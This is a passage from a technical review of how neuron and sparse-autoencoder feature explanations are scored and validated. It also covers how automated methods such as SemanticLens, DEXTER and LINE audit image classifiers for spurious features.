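*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies into one form. Each method measures how well a neuron's activations on a set of inputs match a record of which inputs the description fits. That record comes from labels, human raters or another model. The methods differ in which mismatches they count.

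Let $A$ be the inputs on which the neuron is active and $C$ the inputs that the description fits. Besides the IoU from Network Dissection, which here counts inputs instead of pixels, two common scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Recall is the share of activating inputs that the description fits. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. Some studies swap the two names. In the paper's example, a neuron is active on photographs of two dogs and a cat, but not on photographs of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

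| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo don't affect recall, and "cat" has perfect precision because leaving out the dogs doesn't affect precision. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for both "animal" and "cat".

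Both faults affect studies described earlier. Bau and colleagues collected human ratings that measure something close to recall, so a label that is too broad can still score well. The 80% rule of Dalal and colleagues measures precision, and an overly narrow label can pass it.

### Two sanity checks for scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns the pet example into two tests that any score can take. The Missing Labels Test starts from a correct description and deletes half of its positive labels at random, which makes it too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. In both cases the score should fall. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. These are some of the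 results for real neurons:

| Score | Neurons whose score falls with missing labels | Neurons whose score falls with extra labels | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
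| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

F1 combines precision and recall and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. Two other scores, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, also passed.

Most of the failures occur because many neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs. A description that fits those 10 and 10 others has an accuracy of 99.9%, and so does one that fits no inputs. Their IoUs are 0.5 and 0, respectively. The coverage score in Concept Induction has the same weakness as accuracy. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall passed the Extra Labels Test. Sparse autoencoder features are a harder case because they are trained to be active rarely.

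The choice of test inputs can also make a good metric unreliable. Labelling thousands of inputs is expensive, so many studies of language models take half of their test inputs from the strongest activations and half at random. With 25 of each, correlation no longer passes the check for overly broad descriptions. Such descriptions make most of their mistakes on inputs that don't activate the neuron, and too few of the 50 are of this kind.

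The paper also tests the scores on neurons whose meaning is known, mainly output neurons. For example, the neuron for the class "goldfish" should get the description "goldfish". The paper measures how consistently each score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Correlation did best with 0.88, IoU and F1 each got 0.81, and recall got 0.67. Hidden neurons may behave differently, and passing the two sanity checks does not prove that a score is good.

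Even a good score is misleading if researchers calculate it on the same inputs they used to find the description. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the search for a description as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training looks for a network that matches given labels, while this search looks for a concept that matches a given neuron. Both can overfit. Among 20,000 candidate words, some will by chance match a neuron well on a small set of images.

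### How much the strongest activations leave out

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that people usually look at. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and set one neuron at a time to zero. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they recorded the impact $I_k(x)$ of removing neuron $k$, which averages the change in accuracy and the change in the loss (the quantity that training minimises). They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

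$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I_k(x)|}$$

| Most activating images | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|
| top 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% |
| top 100 (0.2%) | 1.52% |
| top 2% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 77.5% |

The 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly have almost nine times the impact of average images, but together they account for less than 1% of the total. MILAN, a method that writes descriptions with a neural network, uses just 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100. Impact is more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer. The measure adds up absolute changes, so many tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones. The strongest activations may still reveal a neuron's most dramatic effects, but they are a poor basis for describing its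 usual role.

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation on image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present, taken from labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method fits the weights to the whole range of activations and keeps at most ten concepts. One neuron's description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The same neuron responds to dogs at lower activations, which the older methods missed because its top images show snow.

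To test the descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng had a different SigLIP model predict activations on new images from the description alone. For ResNet-50's penultimate layer, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for the weighted sums. The comparison gives the weighted sums an advantage, because the other methods offer only one phrase per neuron and aim to describe the strongest activations. A correlation of 0.38 explains only about 14% of the variance.

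A stricter test replaces the network's real activations with the predicted ones. A score of 1 means the loss on each image stays the same, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the older methods at most 0.02, so even the best of these descriptions are far from able to replace the neuron.

### Describing several ranges of activation

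In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) kept the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas but described each neuron with five of them. They divided the neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm, then searched each range for the formula of up to three labels with the highest IoU. An exhaustive search takes over an hour per neuron for a single range. They cut this to under two minutes by calculating an upper limit on each formula's IoU and skipping formulas that could not have the highest IoU.

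In the last layer of a ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues found that some neurons became more specific as activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another neuron had unrelated labels in different activation ranges, including windmill, closet and amusement park. They judged about 85% of 128 neurons to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. Their criterion is also stricter than Mu and Andreas's, because one unrelated range is enough to make a neuron polysemantic.

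The lowest activation range shows that meaningless labels can score well. Its formulas were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they got this kind of formula in every range. They concluded that the search defaults to such labels when activations are effectively random, and found them in the lowest range of 93% of neurons. Yet this range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, against 0.09 for the highest range. Weak activations and common colours both cover large areas of many images, so they overlap heavily even when the neuron does not detect colour. IoU passes both sanity checks, but comparing the result with an untrained network exposes this problem.

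### Neurons that respond to something missing

A neuron can also be active because something is absent. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a causal definition, in which a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Two connections are enough to produce this behavior. For example, a neuron with a positive weight from a reddish-fur detector and a negative weight from a spaniel-snout detector can be active for reddish fur without that snout. This would help distinguish an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel.

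The images that activate such a neuron most strongly show the fur and necessarily lack spaniel snouts. A person looking at them would write "reddish fur" and have no way to discover how the neuron responds to snouts. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums can also miss this response, because they describe activations after the ReLU has set negative values to zero.

Hesse and colleagues looked for such neurons in three ImageNet classifiers. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a corner of each, and measured the activation again. The patches came either from random images or from the images that activated the neuron least.

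| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Random patches changed activation little, so the large drops in the first two networks are not just a reaction to an odd-looking corner. Some drop was likely, because the patches that caused it were chosen for their low activation, but activation fell even though most of what had activated the neuron was still in the picture. Mu and Andreas's formulas can contain NOT, but patches showing their "NOT" concepts lowered activation no more than random patches did. In those formulas, NOT means only that the neuron's active area doesn't overlap with a label, which doesn't imply that the labelled thing suppresses the neuron.

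Researchers can test a neuron's description more fully by also examining the inputs that activate the neuron least, using the values before the ReLU. Hesse and colleagues did this and found neurons that respond to one dog breed and are suppressed by features of a similar breed, as with the border collie and the Leonberger.

They also showed that a model can use the absence of a feature as a shortcut. They trained classifiers on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. A common correction penalises the model for using the patch as evidence for "benign". After this correction, the model still got only 17% of malignant lesions right when they had a patch, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising both uses raised this to 43%. The same model got 88% of malignant lesions right without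 patches, so it still relied partly on the patches.

### Do sparse autoencoders solve polysemanticity?

In a critical survey of sparse autoencoders covering 138 studies up to October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims: that the features recover the real structure of the activations, that the features' descriptions are accurate, that the model uses the features in its own computation, and that the features help with some task. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others.

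There is good evidence that many features have usable descriptions. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features respond consistently to similar text. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the share of the new snippets that also activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. In a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the 2,061 features they tested scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, and all but 82 of those had a sensitivity above 0.5.

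Lamsiyah and colleagues also see a role for sparse autoencoders in discovery. Researchers who already know which concept to look for should begin with a well-tuned probe on the original activations, but those who don't know what a model has learned need a vocabulary they can reuse across many questions, which a sparse autoencoder can supply. Researchers writing model-level summaries often don't know in advance what the model has learned.

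The 82 exceptions raise doubts because they look interpretable but fail to activate on at least half of the texts they should respond to, and 23 of them fail on at least 80%. Bad test texts do not explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates instead, as "harbour" did for "water" in the boat example.

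Average sensitivity was lower in larger sparse autoencoders, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that depend on long passages, which removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. The results therefore apply only to the more common and simpler features.

A sparse autoencoder may get high interpretability scores without having found anything the model learned. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability and two other tests. Chanin also cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30% of features recurred when the same sparse autoencoder was trained again from a different random start. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work by Heap and colleagues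 in which features from randomised language models often got scores similar to those from trained models. This is another form of the untrained-network problem described by La Rosa and colleagues. It doesn't make every feature meaningless, but interpretability scores need to be compared with a random baseline.

Chanin's study tests six of the measures that researchers use to compare the quality of sparse autoencoders. Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, Chanin also created artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 sparse autoencoders on them. The autoencoders' features matched the known directions only partly, with an average cosine similarity between 0.56 and 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

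Two of the six measures failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a biased probe, removes the features linked to the spurious cue, and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 imperfect sets. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether other classes are unaffected. At its standard setting, it had almost no correlation with how well the features matched the true directions. With 500 features removed, both measures' scores fell during training, as if training made the features worse.

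The most reliable measure uses simple classifiers trained on a handful of features across 113 datasets. Its score varied by 0.2% when Chanin repeated it with new random seeds, but it did not reliably distinguish similar sparse autoencoders. The automated interpretability score was also stable, varying by 0.5%, but Chanin could not check it against the ground truth because the artificial data contain no text.

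Interventions do not settle whether the model itself uses a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small counterexample, based on work by Makelov and colleagues. A layer has three numbers, and the output is the second plus the third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number differs between the inputs, but the output ignores it. Now take a proposed feature that points equally along the first two numbers, and copy its value from A to B:

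$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1,0), \qquad h_B' = h_B + v\,v^\top(h_A - h_B) = (1,1,0)$$

The edit changes the output for B from 0 to 1, as it would if the feature carried the difference between the inputs. But in the unedited network the third number carries that difference, and the edit doesn't change that number. Editing the feature can therefore change the output even though the feature doesn't explain how the unedited network tells the inputs apart.

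The results support using sparse autoencoder features as candidates for a summary, as long as they are tested in the same way as neurons. These features are often easier to describe than neurons, but using them replaces polysemanticity with other problems. Features can miss cases that fit their descriptions, overlap with one another, or fail to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

### What carries over into a summary

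An inaccurate description of a neuron doesn't change the measured error rate on the inputs that activate it, but it can mislead readers who use the description to decide which inputs are risky. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, a model makes 130 errors, 40 of them on the 100 images that activate one neuron. A description that is too broad fits those 100 images and 300 others, on which the model makes 30 errors, so the error rate for images that fit the description is 17.5%, not 40%. A description that is too narrow fits only 50 of the 100 images, so readers who rely on it would overlook the other 50.

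| Group | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% |
| Broad description fits | 400 | 70 | 17.5% | 54% |
| Narrow description fits | 50 | 20 | 40% | 15% |
| All images | 1,000 | 130 | 13% | 100% |

The broad description covers so many correctly classified inputs that the error rate falls close to the base rate of 13%. The narrow description keeps the error rate but misses half of the errors that the neuron had picked out. Summaries that rely on inactive neurons can also be wrong, because a neuron may be inactive even when its concept is present. Something else may suppress it, or, if it is a sparse autoencoder feature, it may fail to respond. In the boat example, if wheels suppress the hull neuron, it would be inactive for a boat on a trailer, and it would be wrong to conclude that there is no hull.

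A reader of a summary should ask for the following:

- A score on new inputs, including ordinary ones that do not activate the neuron. Correlation, IoU and F1 are suitable, but the share of top images that fit the description is not enough.
- The same score for an untrained network or for random features.
- Examples from the middle and bottom of the activation range, before the ReLU where there is one.
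- Near misses, such as a lake-blue car for a "water" neuron, and a check that the description does not fit other neurons equally well. Lamsiyah and colleagues count tests of this kind among the stronger evidence for a description.
- For sparse autoencoder features, their sensitivity and whether they recur when someone repeats the training.

The most direct check tests the summary against the model's errors, without using the neuron. If the summary is that a model misses boats out of the water, someone can collect new photographs of boats on land, guided only by that description, and count how many the model misses.

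## Audits of image classifiers using summaries of their neurons

An audit compares what a classifier's neurons respond to with what the people responsible for it think it should use. Summit's graph of the tench was an informal audit, and Hohman and colleagues had to draw it and notice the hands themselves. SemanticLens, DEXTER and LINE, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, automate much of this search. Each study examines only a few models, so it can reveal that a model relies on an unexpected feature but not how common such reliance is. An audit also needs a way to decide which features a classifier should not use.

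### Salient ImageNet

The studies of DEXTER and LINE borrow that decision from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), a dataset for which crowd workers judged individual neurons. Singla and Feizi call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object but is not part of it, such as the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters.

They first had to choose which neurons to show the workers. Singla, Nushi and colleagues had ranked neurons by how much they reveal about errors, but a model that gets every image right because of the background makes no errors for such a ranking to pick up. Singla and Feizi instead rank neurons by their contribution to the class score. For class $i$ and neuron $j$, the importance is

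$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight from the neuron to the class score.

The neurons came from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small changes to its input. Five workers looked at each of the top five neurons for a class. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the relevant areas, and copies of the images altered to activate it more. They voted on whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Across 232 classes, they judged 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs spurious.

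*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 class-neuron pairs spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious neuron among their top five. In 15 classes, including "dog sled", "volleyball" and "snorkel", all five were spurious. Whether a neuron is judged spurious depends on the class. For example, a neuron that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" and spurious for "ski".

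The workers also checked whether each neuron kept highlighting the same thing in a larger set of images, using a sample of the class's 260 most activating images. They confirmed 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. The 13.2% of spurious pairs they did not confirm is one of the few error rates available for findings of this kind, but it measures only whether the neuron is consistent, not whether the workers were right to call the pair spurious.

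To find out whether other networks use the same features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that activated each neuron and measured the loss of accuracy. For the class "drake" (a male duck), an ordinary ResNet-50 lost more than 40% when the noise covered any of the spurious regions and less than 5% when it covered any of the core ones. This is much stronger evidence that a network relies on a feature than a high activation is. The test is also necessary because the network that supplied the neurons had been trained to withstand small changes to images, and may rely on spurious features more than an ordinary network does. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi compared 42 models and found that such training makes ResNets more sensitive to these features.

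Relying on a spurious feature is sometimes reasonable. For example, the flame in a photograph of a burning matchstick can be so bright that it hides the stick, and the flame is then good evidence that a matchstick is there.

### How SemanticLens works

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe neurons using a vision-language model such as CLIP, which gives similar vectors to images and texts with similar meanings. They released a preprint in January 2025, and their institute, Fraunhofer HHI (2025), announced publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* for that August. The account of the method below follows the preprint.

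For each neuron $k$, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly, 30 of them in the ImageNet experiments. The neuron may respond to only a small part of each image, so a technique called Concept Relevance Propagation traces the activation back to the pixels, and the method crops away areas that contributed almost nothing. The vision-language model $\mathcal{F}$ turns each crop in the resulting set $\mathcal{E}_k$ into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron:

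$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

Averaging emphasizes what the crops have in common over what differs between them. If the neuron is polysemantic, averaging also blends its unrelated meanings into one vector.

The similarity $s$ between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

To search for a concept such as "watermark", the method turns the word into a vector $\vartheta_c$ and looks for the neuron with the highest score

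$$a_k(c) = s(\vartheta_c, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)$$

where $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the vector of an empty prompt. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that the neuron would have to a text with no content. Labelling works in the other direction. The method scores one neuron against a list of labels and keeps the best, or none if every score is below a threshold.

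For an audit, someone writes a list of valid concepts for a class and a list of spurious ones. Each neuron gets its best score from each list:

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{c \,\in\, \text{valid}} a_k(c), \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{c \,\in\, \text{spurious}} a_k(c)$$

Suppose a neuron's best match on the valid list is "curved horns", with a similarity of 0.21, and its best match on the spurious list is "palm tree", with 0.27. Subtracting its similarity to the empty prompt, 0.23, gives a valid score of −0.02 and a spurious score of 0.04, so the neuron probably responds to something spurious. If both scores were negative, the neuron would fit neither list and a person would have to look at its images. The scores describe what the neuron responds to but don't show whether the class depends on it. To measure that dependence, Concept Relevance Propagation divides the class score for an image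 among the neurons.

SemanticLens uses only a neuron's strongest activations, which Oikarinen and Weng found account for a small part of its effect. Dreyer and colleagues tested SemanticLens's labels on 200 neurons in the last layer of ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier. They generated 40 pictures of each candidate label and scored each neuron's response to its own label, from 0 for the weakest response to any label to 1 for the strongest. With ImageNet class names as candidates, SemanticLens scored 0.75, the older CLIP-Dissect 0.71 and random labels 0.06. With the labels from Broden, SemanticLens scored 0.45 and CLIP-Dissect 0.49. SemanticLens's labels are far better than random ones but about as good as CLIP-Dissect's. A label that is too narrow can also score well on this test, just as it can pass the 80% rule of Dalal and colleagues.

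### The "ox" audit

Dreyer and colleagues began their main audit by labelling the neurons that contributed to the class "ox" in ResNet50v2, using a list of expected concepts such as horns, hooves and ploughing. The method flagged some important neurons that matched nothing on the list, and the researchers had to identify these by looking at the images that activated them. They found neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which occur with oxen in the ImageNet photographs.

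The researchers added these concepts to a spurious list that also included carts, mud and grassland, and scored the penultimate layer against both lists. Neurons for curved horns and short, rough fur mattered for the class, as they should, but so did neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The neuron for Indian people also contributed to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", which could be a fairness problem as well as a technical one.

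To test whether these features affect the output, Dreyer and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures that contained them but no ox. They then compared the network's ox scores for these pictures and for real photographs of oxen. When the pictures contained one spurious feature at a time, the scores separated the two sets easily, with an AUROC above 0.98. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUROC fell to 0.91, so a picture without an ox got a higher ox score than a photograph of an ox in about 9% of comparisons. "Ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for more than half of these pictures.

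The same audit of a second network, VGG-16, found neurons for carts and savanna but none for palm trees. When the researchers replaced the savanna in the combined picture with palm trees, ResNet50v2 reacted much more strongly than VGG-16, as expected from the audit. Correctly predicting a difference in behaviour between two models is more convincing evidence than a list of suspicious neurons.

The test shows that these features together raise the ox score. It does not show that the network misses oxen in unusual surroundings, or that it mislabels real photographs, since a class in fifth place is not the network's answer. Dreyer and colleagues also measured a neuron's importance by its highest contribution to any test image, so a single photograph can make a neuron look important.

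They then audited 26 more classes and found that spurious or background features contributed to every one. Examples are snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and an African American person for "steel drum". This result depends heavily on how one separates valid features from spurious ones. For these classes, the researchers compared neurons with a list of around 15 valid concepts, so a legitimate feature missing from the list could look spurious. Some of the valid concepts are backgrounds, such as "running through snow" for the red fox and "open water view" for the pier. The workers for Salient ImageNet, who judged a different network and only five neurons per class, found spurious features in 36% of classes.

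### Correcting a melanoma classifier

SemanticLens can also guide repairs. Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16 they had trained to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions and took the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to check a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The network had learned some of these signs, including the blue-white veil that can indicate melanoma. It also had neurons for red skin, blue sticking plasters and the scale bars of rulers. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to "other", while scale bars contributed slightly more to "melanoma" than to "other".

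The researchers tried two corrections. First, they removed the neurons they had labelled as spurious, 40 of the 512 in the penultimate layer. Separately, they retrained the network after removing training images with these artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts at random into the rest. On test images without artefacts, both corrections raised accuracy a little, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

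When the researchers added artefacts to the test images, however, removing neurons helped only slightly. A red tint still lowered the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity to all three artefacts. The artefacts evidently affected the answer through more than the 40 neurons, so a correct list of spurious neurons can still miss much of the network's reliance on artefacts. Retraining also worked for Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, who added noise outside the core regions of ImageNet pictures and penalised sensitivity to the noisy areas. This raised accuracy under such noise by 12% without lowering it on ordinary pictures. In both studies the changes made in training resembled those in the test, which gave retraining an advantage.

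The drop from the red tint is also puzzling, because if red skin counts towards "other", a tint should make non-melanoma images easier to classify. The tint covered the whole picture, including the lesion, so it may have changed the colours that the network uses to recognise melanoma. In that case, the test measured more than the reliance on red skin that the audit had found.

### DEXTER

Unlike SemanticLens, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a collection of images to run through the network. It uses an image generator to produce pictures that the classifier responds to. DEXTER starts with an incomplete sentence, such as "a picture of a" followed by a gap. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes the sentence, Stable Diffusion generates a picture from it, and the classifier processes the picture. A short list of adjustable numbers placed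 before the sentence steers BERT's choice of words. Because every step is differentiable, DEXTER can calculate how to change these numbers to increase the activation of a chosen neuron or class. It repeats the cycle a thousand times or more.

The quantity it minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \ell(n_k) - \sum_i \log s_{i,y_i}$$

where $n_k$ is the activation of target $k$, and $\ell(n_k)$ is $-n_k$ for a hidden neuron and $-\log n_k$ for a class probability. The second term solves a practical problem: the signal from the picture was too weak by the time it had travelled back through the generator to BERT. For each gap $i$, DEXTER keeps a record of the word $y_i$ with the best average result so far. $s_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that BERT gives this word, and the term rewards BERT for making it likely. With several gaps to fill, the classifier recognised the target class in 12% of the resulting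 pictures without this term and 75% with it.

To report on a class, DEXTER generates 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini describes each picture in a sentence, and a second copy of GPT-4o mini uses the descriptions to write about the class's features and possible biases.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 classes from Salient ImageNet. Workers had judged all five top neurons spurious for 15 of the classes and core for the other 15. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each class and counted how many the classifier assigned to it. DiffExplainer, an earlier method, optimises prompts without turning them into words, so the researchers captioned its pictures and used the captions as prompts.

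| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the class | 43% | 86% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33% | 48% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% |

DEXTER's advantage over naming the class comes almost entirely from the spurious classes, where the classifier often can't identify the class from a picture of the object alone. For "dog sled", none of the five most important neurons responded to a sled. However, the results vary widely between classes.

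Carnemolla and colleagues also tested the written reports by adding the most prominent visual cue from each one to the class name in the Stable Diffusion prompt. The average share of recognised pictures rose from 65% to 81%. It increased for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three, most clearly for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing. This is good evidence that the language model did not invent the cues. But the extra words may also have helped Stable Diffusion draw the object itself more recognisably, so an increase does not prove that the classifier relies on the cue.

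In two other experiments, the researchers knew in advance which groups the classifier would classify less accurately. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. In the part of CelebA used here, the task is to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blonde people are men. DEXTER's words were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. For blonde hair, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

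Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP to sort the training images into groups, such as waterbirds on land, by comparing each image with these words. They then trained a new classifier with a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
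| With the true groups | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |
| With groups from DEXTER | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

The groups from DEXTER worked about as well as the true ones, though average accuracy was a few points lower. LADDER, which uses the dataset to find its groups, did slightly better on the worst group in Waterbirds, with 92.4%. DEXTER needs no data to find the words, but sorting the images and retraining require the images and their class labels.

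In the last experiment, Carnemolla and colleagues deliberately biased a network using FairFaces, a collection of photographs balanced across demographic groups. They trained one network on balanced data to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, and another on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. The reports on the second network mentioned the excess of men and of women, and those on the balanced network did not call either class biased overall. But the report on the biased network's younger class listed suspected biases in skin tone and facial features first, though the researchers had introduced neither, and described the focus on men as slight. A reader who did not know which bias had been introduced could easily have investigated the wrong one.

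The researchers also compared each report with one that the same language model wrote from training images. The average text similarity was 0.90, but two reports with the same structure about the same age group will be similar anyway, so this is weaker support than it seems. Human raters gave the reports about four points out of five.

### LINE

DEXTER needs gradients, so it requires access to the classifier's internals and a generator through which it can calculate them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses trial and error instead. It begins with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggests a new concept based on these names and their scores. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds,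 the language model tries to summarise the best concepts in a more general one, and LINE returns the concept with the highest score.

For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the final concept for 25% of neurons, and the rest kept a name from the initial list. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. However, the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or damaged the rest of the picture.

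LINE beat three other labelling methods on a benchmark that uses generated pictures. On real images, the correlation between neurons' activations and how well each image fitted the label averaged only 0.047 for LINE and 0.024 to 0.041 for the other methods. A label that produces striking pictures can therefore be a poor description of how the neuron behaves on ordinary ones.

For neurons that Salient ImageNet lists as spurious, LINE's pictures produced stronger activations on average than DEXTER's. They often produced weaker activations than DiffExplainer's pictures, which contain visual noise that people cannot interpret. LINE found similar biases to the other two methods without using gradients, but it missed a neuron for graduation clothing because none of the class names it started from was close enough to lead the language model to that concept. DEXTER seems less dependent on its starting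 point. Its average score barely changed when Carnemolla and colleagues started its search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger".

| System | What it needs besides the classifier | Access to the classifier | Who or what identifies a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet | training images and a second, robust network | outputs only, for the noise test | a vote by crowd workers |
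| SemanticLens | images and a vision-language model | activations and internal weights | the auditor's lists and inspection |
| DEXTER | an image generator and language models | gradients | a language model's report |
| LINE | an image generator and a language model | activations | whoever reads the labels |

DEXTER and LINE both rely on image generators, which limits where they can work. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that medical and satellite imaging may lack good generators, and Dreyer and colleagues had to alter real photographs in the melanoma study because Stable Diffusion was not available for skin lesions.

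### Missed features and actual errors

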